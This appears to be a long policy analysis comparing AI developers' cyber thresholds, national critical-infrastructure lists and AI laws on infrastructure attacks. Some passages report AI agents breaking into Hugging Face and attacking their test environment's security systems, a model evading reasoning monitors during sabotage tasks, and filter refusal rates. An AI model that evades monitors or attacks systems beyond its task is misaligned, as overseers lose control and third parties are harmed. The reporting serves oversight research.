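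An industrial test would probably have changed little for Astra, which was already in the top tier and subject to OpenAI's strictest duties. A poor score on a simulated substation would not have lowered its tier, because meeting either half of the threshold is enough. The test would matter more for a model that fell below Critical on browsers, or if OpenAI had safeguards specifically for industrial misuse.

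OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies a stricter limit to accounts it considers high-risk. Its stated aim is to stop people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in "hardened critical systems" or to attack "hardened targets" from start to finish. A request for help attacking a poorly defended pumping station falls outside that description, though Astra's general safeguards may still block it.

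The other danger OpenAI planned for was that the model might act harmfully without a malicious user. It ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard exploit tasks and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Such an attack makes it even harder to judge severity by target before release, because no person has chosen a target and the model may pick one during a task.

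The result is reassuring, but the safeguards also rely on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that these monitors had become less dependable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

### Anthropic's two documents

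Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, separate from the document it uses to comply with the law. The voluntary policy has four thresholds. The first two cover known and new chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The third covers AI systems that are used in high-stakes settings and might carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up research.

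Attacks on infrastructure could come under the sabotage threshold, but only in an extreme case. The threshold applies when an AI system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. An AI system that caused a regional blackout would not meet it on that ground alone. The policy also mentions energy in the threshold for automated research, but as an example of a field in which rapid progress might upset the balance of power between countries, not in connection with attacks on power stations.

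Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber tiers, but its Frontier Compliance Framework does. Anthropic published the framework to comply with a Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "cyber offense" alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area.

The voluntary policy also requires regular risk reports, which follow its list of threats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the second report, says that the report covers four threats and gives cyber neither a chapter nor a formal rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also leaves out cyber, and lists three threats because it combines chemical and biological weapons.

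Even so, the blogger found that cyber accounted for more of the changes in the report than anything else. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", mainly because Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In the report, Anthropic also counts improvement on cyberattack tests as one sign of successful distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers.

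According to the same account, Anthropic also held Mythos 5 back from general release after tests showed a large advance in offensive cyber ability. It waited until it had safeguards ready for Fable 5, the same model with filters that block more requests. Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only, through a programme for securing important software. The restriction resembled OpenAI's limits on Astra's advanced uses, but OpenAI acted under a threshold it had published, while Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold.

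### Where infrastructure does appear

Anthropic's filters give infrastructure a more definite role than its thresholds do. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The prohibited group includes ransomware, malware development, "cyber-physical sabotage" and attacks on the internet's backbone. The last two are defined partly by their targets. xAI also names targets in a test of whether its model refuses to help with serious crimes. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists destroying physical infrastructure and hacking digital infrastructure as separate crimes, both "in critical sectors".

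Target-based rules work better in filters than in thresholds, because a filter can act on any target or equipment a user mentions. But a refusal test cannot replace a capability test, because a model that refuses to explain how to damage a turbine may still be able to give accurate instructions, and someone who steals the model could remove the refusals.

Filters block some legitimate requests and miss some harmful ones. An engineer defending a water plant may ask the same questions as an attacker, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that defenders and attackers often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. An attacker can also hide the target or spread the work across many harmless-looking requests. Partly for this reason, according to the blogger, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns over time.

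AI developers most often cite infrastructure as a reason for setting cyber thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names hospitals and the energy grid as essential services that need protection now that models can find serious flaws on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by leading developers, suggests a way to turn such concerns into thresholds. It advises developers to start with the worst plausible outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises them to break an attack into the steps an attacker must complete and to state the skills, tools and resources the attack requires.

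Developers can easily include infrastructure in their description of the worst outcome but leave it out of their tests. Most of the steps in an attack on a power company, such as finding a flaw and moving through a network, are the same as in an attack on a bank. A developer can test those steps with browsers and simulated offices, where it already has good tests and experienced staff. Making the equipment do damage is the step specific to the power company, and it is the hardest for an AI company to simulate. If developers followed the Forum's advice to state the required skills, and included knowledge of the physical process, readers could at least see what the tests omit.

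Tests on industrial systems exist outside the developers' frameworks, such as the AI Security Institute's industrial range and the substation tasks by Keppler and colleagues, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't base any cyber tier on scores from these two tests.

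## Borrowing national lists of critical sectors

A drafter who wants an infrastructure tier doesn't need to invent a list of targets, because many governments already have one. The EU's AI Act, for example, takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an earlier EU law on essential services. But governments wrote these lists to decide which organisations to advise, protect or regulate, so they can be a poor measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

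### Sectors, services and named operators

A government can define critical infrastructure by sector (such as energy), by service (such as supplying drinking water), or by naming particular sites and companies. The United States does all three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a 2001 law covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would be debilitating for security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidential directives define 16 sectors, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, coordinates work across them. CISA has also defined 55 "national critical functions", and a 2007 law requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, to keep a classified list of priority assets.

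The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive defines critical infrastructure as anything necessary to provide a service that is crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to name their "critical entities" in eleven sectors. An operator qualifies if it provides an essential service, its infrastructure is in that state, and an incident would cause significant disruption. The state judges significance by the number of users, how far other sectors depend on the service, the degree and duration of the harm, the operator's market share, the area affected, and whether people have alternatives.

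The CER Directive deals with floods, accidents and terrorism and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, which the EU adopted on the same day. Article 1 of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022) imposes security and reporting duties on the types of organisation listed in its two annexes, and on every critical entity that a state names under the CER Directive. Most organisations in the annexes are covered automatically if they are medium-sized or larger, roughly at least 50 staff or €10 million in turnover. A small water supplier may therefore have no NIS2 duties until its government names it as a critical entity.

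The UK's official definition covers infrastructure whose loss could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. NPSA's *Contact Us*, a page from the National Protective Security Authority, adds that some sites count because they could endanger the public, even if nobody depends on their services. The page gives the total number of sectors as 13 but lists 14, probably because nobody updated it after the government added data centres. The list is government policy and creates no cybersecurity duties. Those come from the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which cover operators in only five sectors.

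Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lists sectors and defines classes of asset within them. China's Cybersecurity Law and regulations from 2021 protect "critical information infrastructure", meaning networks and information systems whose failure or data leaks could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest. The regulations name eight fields, and the authorities responsible for each field decide which systems qualify.

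| List | Main basis | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2001 statute for the definition; presidential directives for the sectors | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; defence industry; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear; transport; water and wastewater |
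| EU: CER | Directive 2022/2557 | Energy; transport; banking; financial market infrastructure; health; drinking water; waste water; digital infrastructure; public administration; space; food |
| EU: NIS2 | Directive 2022/2555 | All the CER sectors, plus management of IT services for businesses; post; waste management; chemicals; manufacturing; digital providers; research |
| United Kingdom | Government policy | Chemicals; civil nuclear; communications; data centres; defence; emergency services; energy; finance; food; government; health; space; transport; water |
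| Australia | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Communications; data storage or processing; financial services and markets; water and sewerage; energy; health care and medical; higher education and research; food and grocery; transport; space technology; defence industry |
| China | Cybersecurity Law; 2021 regulations | Public communications and information services; energy; transport; water conservancy; finance; public services; e-government; defence science and industry; other important fields |

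Energy, transport, water and finance appear on every list, but the lists differ on other sectors. The United States made election systems a subsector of government facilities in January 2017, and no other list names them. The CER Directive covers public administration only in central government, so it could miss an election run by local councils. Space is a sector in the EU, the UK and Australia but not in the United States. Only the UK makes data centres a separate sector, while the EU puts them under digital infrastructure and Australia under data storage. The American food sector includes farms and restaurants, but the CER Directive covers only wholesalers, logistics firms and large-scale industrial producers.

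The United States counts carmakers as part of critical manufacturing, and the EU's NIS2 directive lists them in its second annex, but the UK's list of critical sectors doesn't include manufacturing. Jaguar Land Rover was therefore outside all 14 British sectors when it was attacked.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The US still had 16 critical infrastructure sectors in August 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The institutions around them have changed more. In March 2025 DHS ended the arrangements for confidential talks between companies and agencies, which had been in place since 2006, and President Trump ordered states and local governments to take on more of the work of protecting infrastructure. DHS proposed a replacement for the talks in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

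Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, a member state has a month to notify each critical entity it names, and the main duties start ten months after notification. An operator named on the last permitted day may have no CER duties until June 2027. China raised the penalties in its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026.

The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the 2018 regulations to data centres and large providers of outsourced IT. It was still before Parliament in early December, with a House of Lords debate due on the 7th, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

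### Why the lists are so broad

Planners may include marginal assets because they lose little by doing so and may regret leaving out an important one. In 2003 DHS listed 160 key assets in a database. It then asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the total had reached 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations individually. Companies may also want to be on a list. Johnson reports that designation gives them access, often free, to security software, threat intelligence and help after an incident.

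Reporting rules are broad for a different reason. An agency learns more about attackers if more victims have to report. CISA's proposed rule under a 2022 reporting law would cover organisations above a certain size in any of the 16 sectors, even if they own nothing that meets the 2001 definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA justifies the size threshold on the grounds that attackers are more likely to target large organisations and that the consequences are likely to be worse.

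Lists tend to become narrower when they impose burdensome duties. Australia's eleven sectors cover much of the economy, but a water utility is a critical asset only if it serves at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections, and a hospital only if it has a general intensive care unit. A top tier for AI models can also be burdensome, since it may halt development, which is a reason to borrow a narrow list, if any.

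But a government may leave small operators off a narrow list to spare them paperwork, not because an attack on them would be harmless. That reason doesn't apply to an AI tier, where the developer does the compliance work.

### What happens when an AI definition imports a list

The United States has already used one of these lists for another purpose. In March 2020 CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were essential to critical infrastructure. Some states gave the guidelines legal force by writing them into their rules on pandemic closures. Businesses cited them to justify staying open, and labour groups and local authorities disputed some of these claims.

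Suppose an AI framework puts a model in its top tier if the model can substantially help someone attack an organisation in a listed sector. If the framework used the American list, this would include attacks on dental practices, which belong to the healthcare sector. Taking over a dentist's booking computer requires no more skill than taking over a florist's, so almost any model with useful hacking ability would reach the top tier. The drafter could avoid this by borrowing the legal rules that determine which organisations within a sector are covered. The CER annex also includes healthcare providers of every size, but a government is unlikely to name a dental practice as a critical entity. The NIS2 size rule would also exclude most dental practices.

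The lists can also miss a company that many essential services depend on. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The outage was an accident, but an attacker who gained control of a similar supplier's updates could cause the same disruption deliberately and make it harder to reverse.

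Whether an attack on such a supplier would count depends on the list. The American information technology sector includes software makers. The CER annex covers cloud services, data centres and several kinds of network operator, but has no category for a company that only sells security software. NIS2 includes companies that manage other organisations' security, which could cover some of CrowdStrike's business. None of the 14 British sectors is an obvious fit, but the law firm TLT's summary, *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, notes that the Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers.

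If a drafter instead counted the supplier's customers because they include hospitals and airlines, almost any serious flaw in popular software would qualify, as with the browser chain.

Because the lists differ by country, a model could also be in two tiers at once. For example, a model that succeeds in a test on a simulated car factory but fails similar tests on water and power would reach the infrastructure tier under the American list but not under the British one. The developer would probably apply the stricter result everywhere, because it is hard to release a model in one country and keep it out of another, so in practice the country with the longest list would set the tier for everyone.

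Amendments cause a similar problem over time. The UK listed nine critical sectors in 2013, according to the Cabinet Office's *SRP Public Summary 2013* (2013), and 13 by 2015–16. It designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, according to ITPro's *Data centers will now be classed as critical national infrastructure* (2024). A model that could disrupt data centres but no other listed target would have moved up a tier that day, even though its abilities had not changed.

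The United States might next add AI itself to its list. Johnson describes a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to designate frontier models, their weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models at scale as critical infrastructure. Under that definition, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents would probably count as an attack on it. A drafter could adopt a list as it stood on a fixed date, which would keep the tiers stable, but someone would have to update the definition as the economy changes.

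Some designations are also secret. The classified American list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in its higher level. Australia restricts disclosure of which assets its minister has declared to be "systems of national significance", and China notifies operators without publishing a list. The CER Directive requires governments to tell critical entities about their status but does not require public disclosure.

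Keeping a national list secret would cause less trouble for tests before release than for a filter on users' requests. Testers work with simulated plants, so they need to know what kind and size of plant is critical, but not the names of real ones. A developer running a filter could not tell whether a particular pumping station was on the list.

### The case for borrowing

With a shared definition, regulators and courts do not have to decide again what "critical infrastructure" means. The American definition has been in force for 25 years and Congress often refers to it in other laws. The Congressional Research Service believes this gives companies some predictability.

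Sectors on existing lists also have reporting channels and regulators who know the equipment. Under the British Bill, an operator would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. If AI developers used the same categories, officials could more easily match a developer's report of misuse with a victim's report of an attack.

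These benefits come mostly after an attack, when the target is known. The definition works well in American sentencing guidelines, which provide for tougher sentences when hacking disrupted critical infrastructure or was intended to. A judge can decide from the facts of the case whether the victim qualifies. A model awaiting release has no victim yet, so borrowed terms are easier to defend in rules about incidents than in capability thresholds.

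### People served and time before harm

A drafter could also borrow the tests that governments use to shorten their lists. Since 2009 DHS has chosen assets for its classified list using set thresholds for four possible consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and effects on national security. The CER criteria are similar but leave more to judgement.

The number of people served is the simplest of these measures, and it separates a dental practice from a city's water supply. But a threshold for each operator can miss an attack on many small ones. The Minnesota town of Braham has about 1,700 people, far below a threshold of 100,000, and an attacker would need to disrupt 59 towns of that size to affect more than 100,000 people. An attack on many operators is plausible, since the Minnesota attackers targeted more than 30 water systems. Counting everyone whom one campaign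 could affect would make more sense for an AI tier.

Governments sometimes use a facility's size as a proxy for the number of people it serves. The UK government's *Data centres* sets out a threshold of 1 megawatt of power supplied to computing equipment, or 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner. Operators can measure power easily, but it does not show who depends on the machines. When two data centres serving a single NHS trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave, three hospitals lost most of their clinical IT. An amendment by Baroness Kidron, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have let the regulator, Ofcom, include a data centre of any size if an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or society. This would cover small but important sites, though it would also make the rule harder to predict.

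The time before harm begins adds something that a count of customers leaves out. A town with a full water tower can manage for hours without a pump, and a food wholesaler's customers may have stock for several days, while some hospital patients need help within minutes. If an outage lasts *D* days, reserves last *B* days and the service has *N* users, a rough measure of the harm is

*N* × (*D* − *B*), or zero if the reserves outlast the outage.

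Braham scores zero because its reserve tank lasted until the pump was working again. With an empty tank, the same two-hour outage would have scored about 140 person-days. Like Peterson's impacted people days, the measure weights every user equally, and it doesn't cover an attack that poisons the water or causes an explosion. None of the laws in the table ranks infrastructure this way, though the CER Directive comes close because its criteria include both the duration of the harm and the availability of alternatives.

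Both measures require knowledge that a developer may not have. Several American states told government auditors that they lacked the expertise to model how a failure would spread through complex infrastructure, and CISA said the resulting list was of little use. Britain has tried to gather the information more systematically. NCSC's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer* describes a process in which departments identify essential functions, the systems that provide them and the organisations that run those systems, and then record what would happen if a system failed. A developer could use this kind of information to build a realistic test if the government were willing to share it.

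Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reports that CISA recently picked about 100 companies for talks on strengthening their defences. It started with companies that provide the most important functions and kept those that also matched five to six years of intelligence about what foreign adversaries valued. This selection is far narrower than the 16 sectors, but adversaries' interests can change, and an AI agent that chooses its own target may not share them. The list also grows once CISA considers what each company depends on. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, gave the example of a port, where the agency would also need to talk to the electricity and telecommunications suppliers.

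## How laws and codes on AI mention infrastructure

Laws and official guidance on AI mention infrastructure for three reasons: a hacker might use an AI model to attack a water company, the company might let an AI system run its pumps, and the developer might have to report a loss of supply that AI contributed to. Rules about attacks mostly bind the companies that develop general-purpose models, while rules about AI used to run infrastructure bind whoever builds or uses that system. Reporting rules apply only after something has gone wrong. Drafters often use the same words in all three kinds of rules, so a law can mention critical infrastructure several times without ranking an attack on it above any other attack.

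### The EU's definition

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines critical infrastructure as the CER Directive does, as any asset, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service".

The AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure covers office computers as well as computers that control industrial equipment. A hospital's patient records count if the hospital cannot treat people without them. The definition also applies whether or not a government has named the operator as a critical entity. A dentist's booking computer might therefore count, though this would usually have no effect because the Act's other conditions, such as a serious disruption, would not be met.

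### AI systems that help run infrastructure

The Act places its heaviest duties for AI products on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, they are listed because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. The list is shorter than the CER Directive's eleven sectors and leaves out railways, hospitals and food, though other parts of the Act cover some of these. The Austrian regulator RTR uses a Venn diagram to explain how the two laws relate.

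In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a water company buys an AI system to run its tower pump when electricity is cheapest. The system would be high-risk only if a mistake could endanger people, for example by emptying the tower that supplies a hospital.

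McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the listing a "narrow gateway". Examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk suggest that it is also hard to tell which systems the listing covers. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, but an AI tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not, because the pipeline's safety systems work without it. For power grids, the Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, although a manufacturer could probably describe the same product either way.

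The Commission also excludes AI that monitors a grid's communications for intruders, because its sole purpose is cybersecurity and it operates separately from the equipment that controls the grid. The high-risk listing is therefore little help for ranking cyberattacks. It does not cover an attacker's model, since nobody intended that model to be a safety component.

The 2026 regulation keeps national authorities in charge of high-risk infrastructure systems, even when one company develops both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. If OpenAI sold waterworks a safety system that ran on its model Astra, a national regulator would examine the system. The Commission's AI Office would supervise Astra and judge how well it could attack pumps, even though the national regulator would have the staff who understand them.

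### AI models that could help attackers

The Act deals with attackers mainly through its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, rights or society. The definition doesn't mention specific targets, such as infrastructure.

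The Act mentions infrastructure in one of its recitals, which are introductory passages that explain a law without creating duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists concerns including "offensive cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws, and the effects of a model's tools, such as "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".

A developer that followed this separation would test for both hacking ability and skill with physical equipment. But the recital lists the physical capacity under "interaction and tool use", which may refer to an AI agent that already has legitimate access to a plant.

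The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models addresses hacking and infrastructure together again. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories have to consider, and describes it as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)". A model might do this by making attacks possible for less skilled people or by increasing the damage an attack could do. The examples that follow are all skills or methods, such as automatically discovering flaws and writing exploits.

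Under the code's glossary, whatever follows "including" is the minimum that the term requires, which is a stronger meaning than the word has in Microsoft's threshold. A signatory that assesses cyber offence therefore has to consider attacks on critical systems. Infrastructure comes after "e.g.", so it is only an example of a critical system, and the glossary does not define critical systems. A developer could argue that it has met the requirement by testing its model on browsers and operating systems, which nearly every essential service uses.

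Under the code, developers should define their own tiers in terms of model capabilities, describe the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier they have reached. A developer could add a tier for skill with industrial equipment but does not have to.

Other parts of the code give stronger grounds for industrial tests. It lists "capabilities to control physical systems" and access to critical infrastructure as possible sources of risk. It also requires testing teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. If a developer identified sabotage of a chemical plant as a plausible scenario, a team with no experience of industrial processes would struggle to meet that requirement.

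In the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council describe codes like this one as having "limited legal effect". A developer that follows one is not legally presumed to have complied with the Act, though it can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Damage to infrastructure as a reportable incident

The EU gives infrastructure something like a separate tier only in its reporting rules. Under the code, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the attack.

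A developer would thus have to report the destruction of a substation eight days sooner than a death. The drafters may have wanted authorities to hear of a failure before it spread to other services. If so, "irreversible" is an odd condition, because it excludes the disruptions that a quick response would shorten most.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the phrase for high-risk systems. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft in September 2025, as announced in its *AI Act* (2025). The draft sets a low threshold for "serious", which a "disruption in social and economic activities" may be enough to meet. The threshold for "irreversible" is much higher. The Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contamination of water, soil or air, and the loss of a rail junction or substation that would take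 years to replace. Permanently losing essential records, such as patient data, also counts.

The draft's standard depends on whether the harm is permanent, not on whether the attack hits office computers or machinery. The attack on Braham's water plant would not meet it, because the water was flowing again within a couple of hours. Ransomware that cancelled ten days of hospital treatment would not meet it either if the hospital could restore its records from backups. If the records were permanently lost, the same attack would qualify even if the attacker never touched any control equipment.

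Under the draft, a developer that is unsure whether the damage is permanent should send an initial report within two days. This makes the condition less strict, since few people know by the second day whether a plant can be repaired. The draft does not apply to general-purpose models, but the code uses the same phrase, so developers of those models would probably look to the draft for guidance.

The Act's wording covers deliberate attacks less clearly. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the listed harms. In the draft, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, but a model that helps a hacker break into a power company may be performing exactly as designed. The draft also mentions "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could include hacking, but its examples are mostly errors, such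 as a wrong diagnosis. The code avoids this problem by requiring only that the model's involvement led to the harm.

The code also adds cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the Act's list of harms. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that, under the Act, stealing a company's data is not a serious incident unless it seriously harms property or infringes rights that EU law protects.

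### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

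The early cases concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Euronews reported on the AI Office's response in October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

The Act is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported, according to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article on the news site Euractiv. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no official report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

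The Hugging Face break-in would most naturally fall under the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The victim's sector alone does not change the deadline, so an identical break-in at a power company would probably have the same one unless it caused lasting disruption.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* examined the AI Act's coverage of malicious use in general and found it uneven. In infrastructure, for example, the Act regulates an AI pressure sensor in detail but relies largely on the developer's own assessment for a model that could help someone falsify the sensor's readings.

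### Federal policy in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined dangerous models by capability, including those that could enable "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against "a wide range of potential targets". The order did not require any of the targets to be infrastructure, so a model that could defeat many kinds of office software would have met the description. A model that could sabotage only one make of industrial controller might not have, because its range of targets might have been too narrow.

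A separate section of the order required the agencies responsible for each critical sector to assess how using AI there might make failures and attacks more likely, and required DHS to write safety guidelines for operators. DHS published the guidelines in April 2024. They divide the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure depends on, and failures in the design or use of those systems.

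The DHS categories distinguish an attacker's AI from an operator's AI more clearly than most later texts do. They do not rank attacks and do not need to. Every reader of the guidelines runs infrastructure, so a higher tier for attacks on infrastructure would include every attack they face.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, kept the same separation in a looser form. It recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, and separately proposes a centre for critical infrastructure sectors to share information about AI-related threats. The plan sets no severity tiers for models. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which put the states' definitions at risk too.

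### California's change of wording

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 but which did not become law, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties or very costly damage from "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", if a model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure resembled the federal one but concerned effects within the state.

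Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". The definition of that term again sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Its cyber clause covers cyberattacks on any target, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

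SB 1047 had also contained a separate clause for crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and that clause did not depend on the target. SB 53 in effect kept the clause on autonomous conduct, added cyberattacks to it, and dropped the clause on infrastructure. The two laws would treat some attacks very differently:

| Attack causing enough harm to meet both minimums | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
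|---|---|---|
| A hacker follows a model's precise instructions to black out a city | Covered by the infrastructure clause | Probably not covered, because a person directs the attack |
| An AI agent blacks out a city without supervision | Covered | Covered |
| An AI agent shuts down a carmaker without supervision | Probably covered by the clause on autonomous crimes | Covered |
| A hacker follows a model's precise instructions to shut down a carmaker | Covered only if the carmaker is critical infrastructure or the harm is comparably grave | Probably not covered |

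The attack in the first row matters most for the debate about an infrastructure tier, because most people who worry about AI and power grids have in mind, at least for now, a person who gets help from a model. On a plain reading, SB 53 does not cover such an attack, however many people lose electricity. A drafter who wanted to remove the target from SB 1047 could have deleted only the words "on critical infrastructure", and the remaining text would have covered all four rows.

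Newsom's veto message does not explain why the infrastructure wording disappeared. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models and did not consider whether an AI system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not object to protecting infrastructure, and he listed threats to it among the current risks that other bills addressed. He signed one of those bills, which requires the state's emergency office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to California's infrastructure.

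The most likely explanation is that the purpose of the law changed. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts he had convened recommended in June 2025 that California focus on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 largely follows that advice. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to sue over some harms, so its drafters had reason to define them precisely. A looser description can be enough in SB 53 because it mainly requires developers to publish their own policies. This is an inference from the two texts, and political bargaining may have mattered as much.

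SB 53 also lets developers bring infrastructure back in through their own policies. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the law allows several tiers. Anthropic's framework for complying with the law, for example, includes cyber tiers. A developer could define a tier by a model's skill with industrial equipment, but the law does not require this.

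New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, mentioned neither infrastructure nor cyberattacks. It covered harm from weapons of mass destruction and from models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 and adopted that law's definition of catastrophic risk. The amended act therefore mentions cyberattacks but does not specify their targets. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

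### Texts from other countries and organisations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions of an AI incident that the EU tries to follow and the Commission quotes in its draft guidance. An "AI incident" includes any disruption of critical infrastructure that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. For a "serious AI incident", the disruption must be serious and irreversible. The Braham attack would have been an AI incident, but not a serious one, if AI had contributed to it. An event that could have caused harm but did not is an "AI hazard".

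The OECD applies similar categories in a public database that sorts news reports automatically. One entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, is about hackers who used Claude and GPT models against the water utility in Monterrey. They got into its IT systems but failed to breach its operational technology. The event is classified as an incident because the hackers stole data, according to the AI-generated explanation. The failed attempt on the operational technology alone would presumably have been a hazard. A count of incidents at water companies would include this one, even though the water supply was not interrupted.

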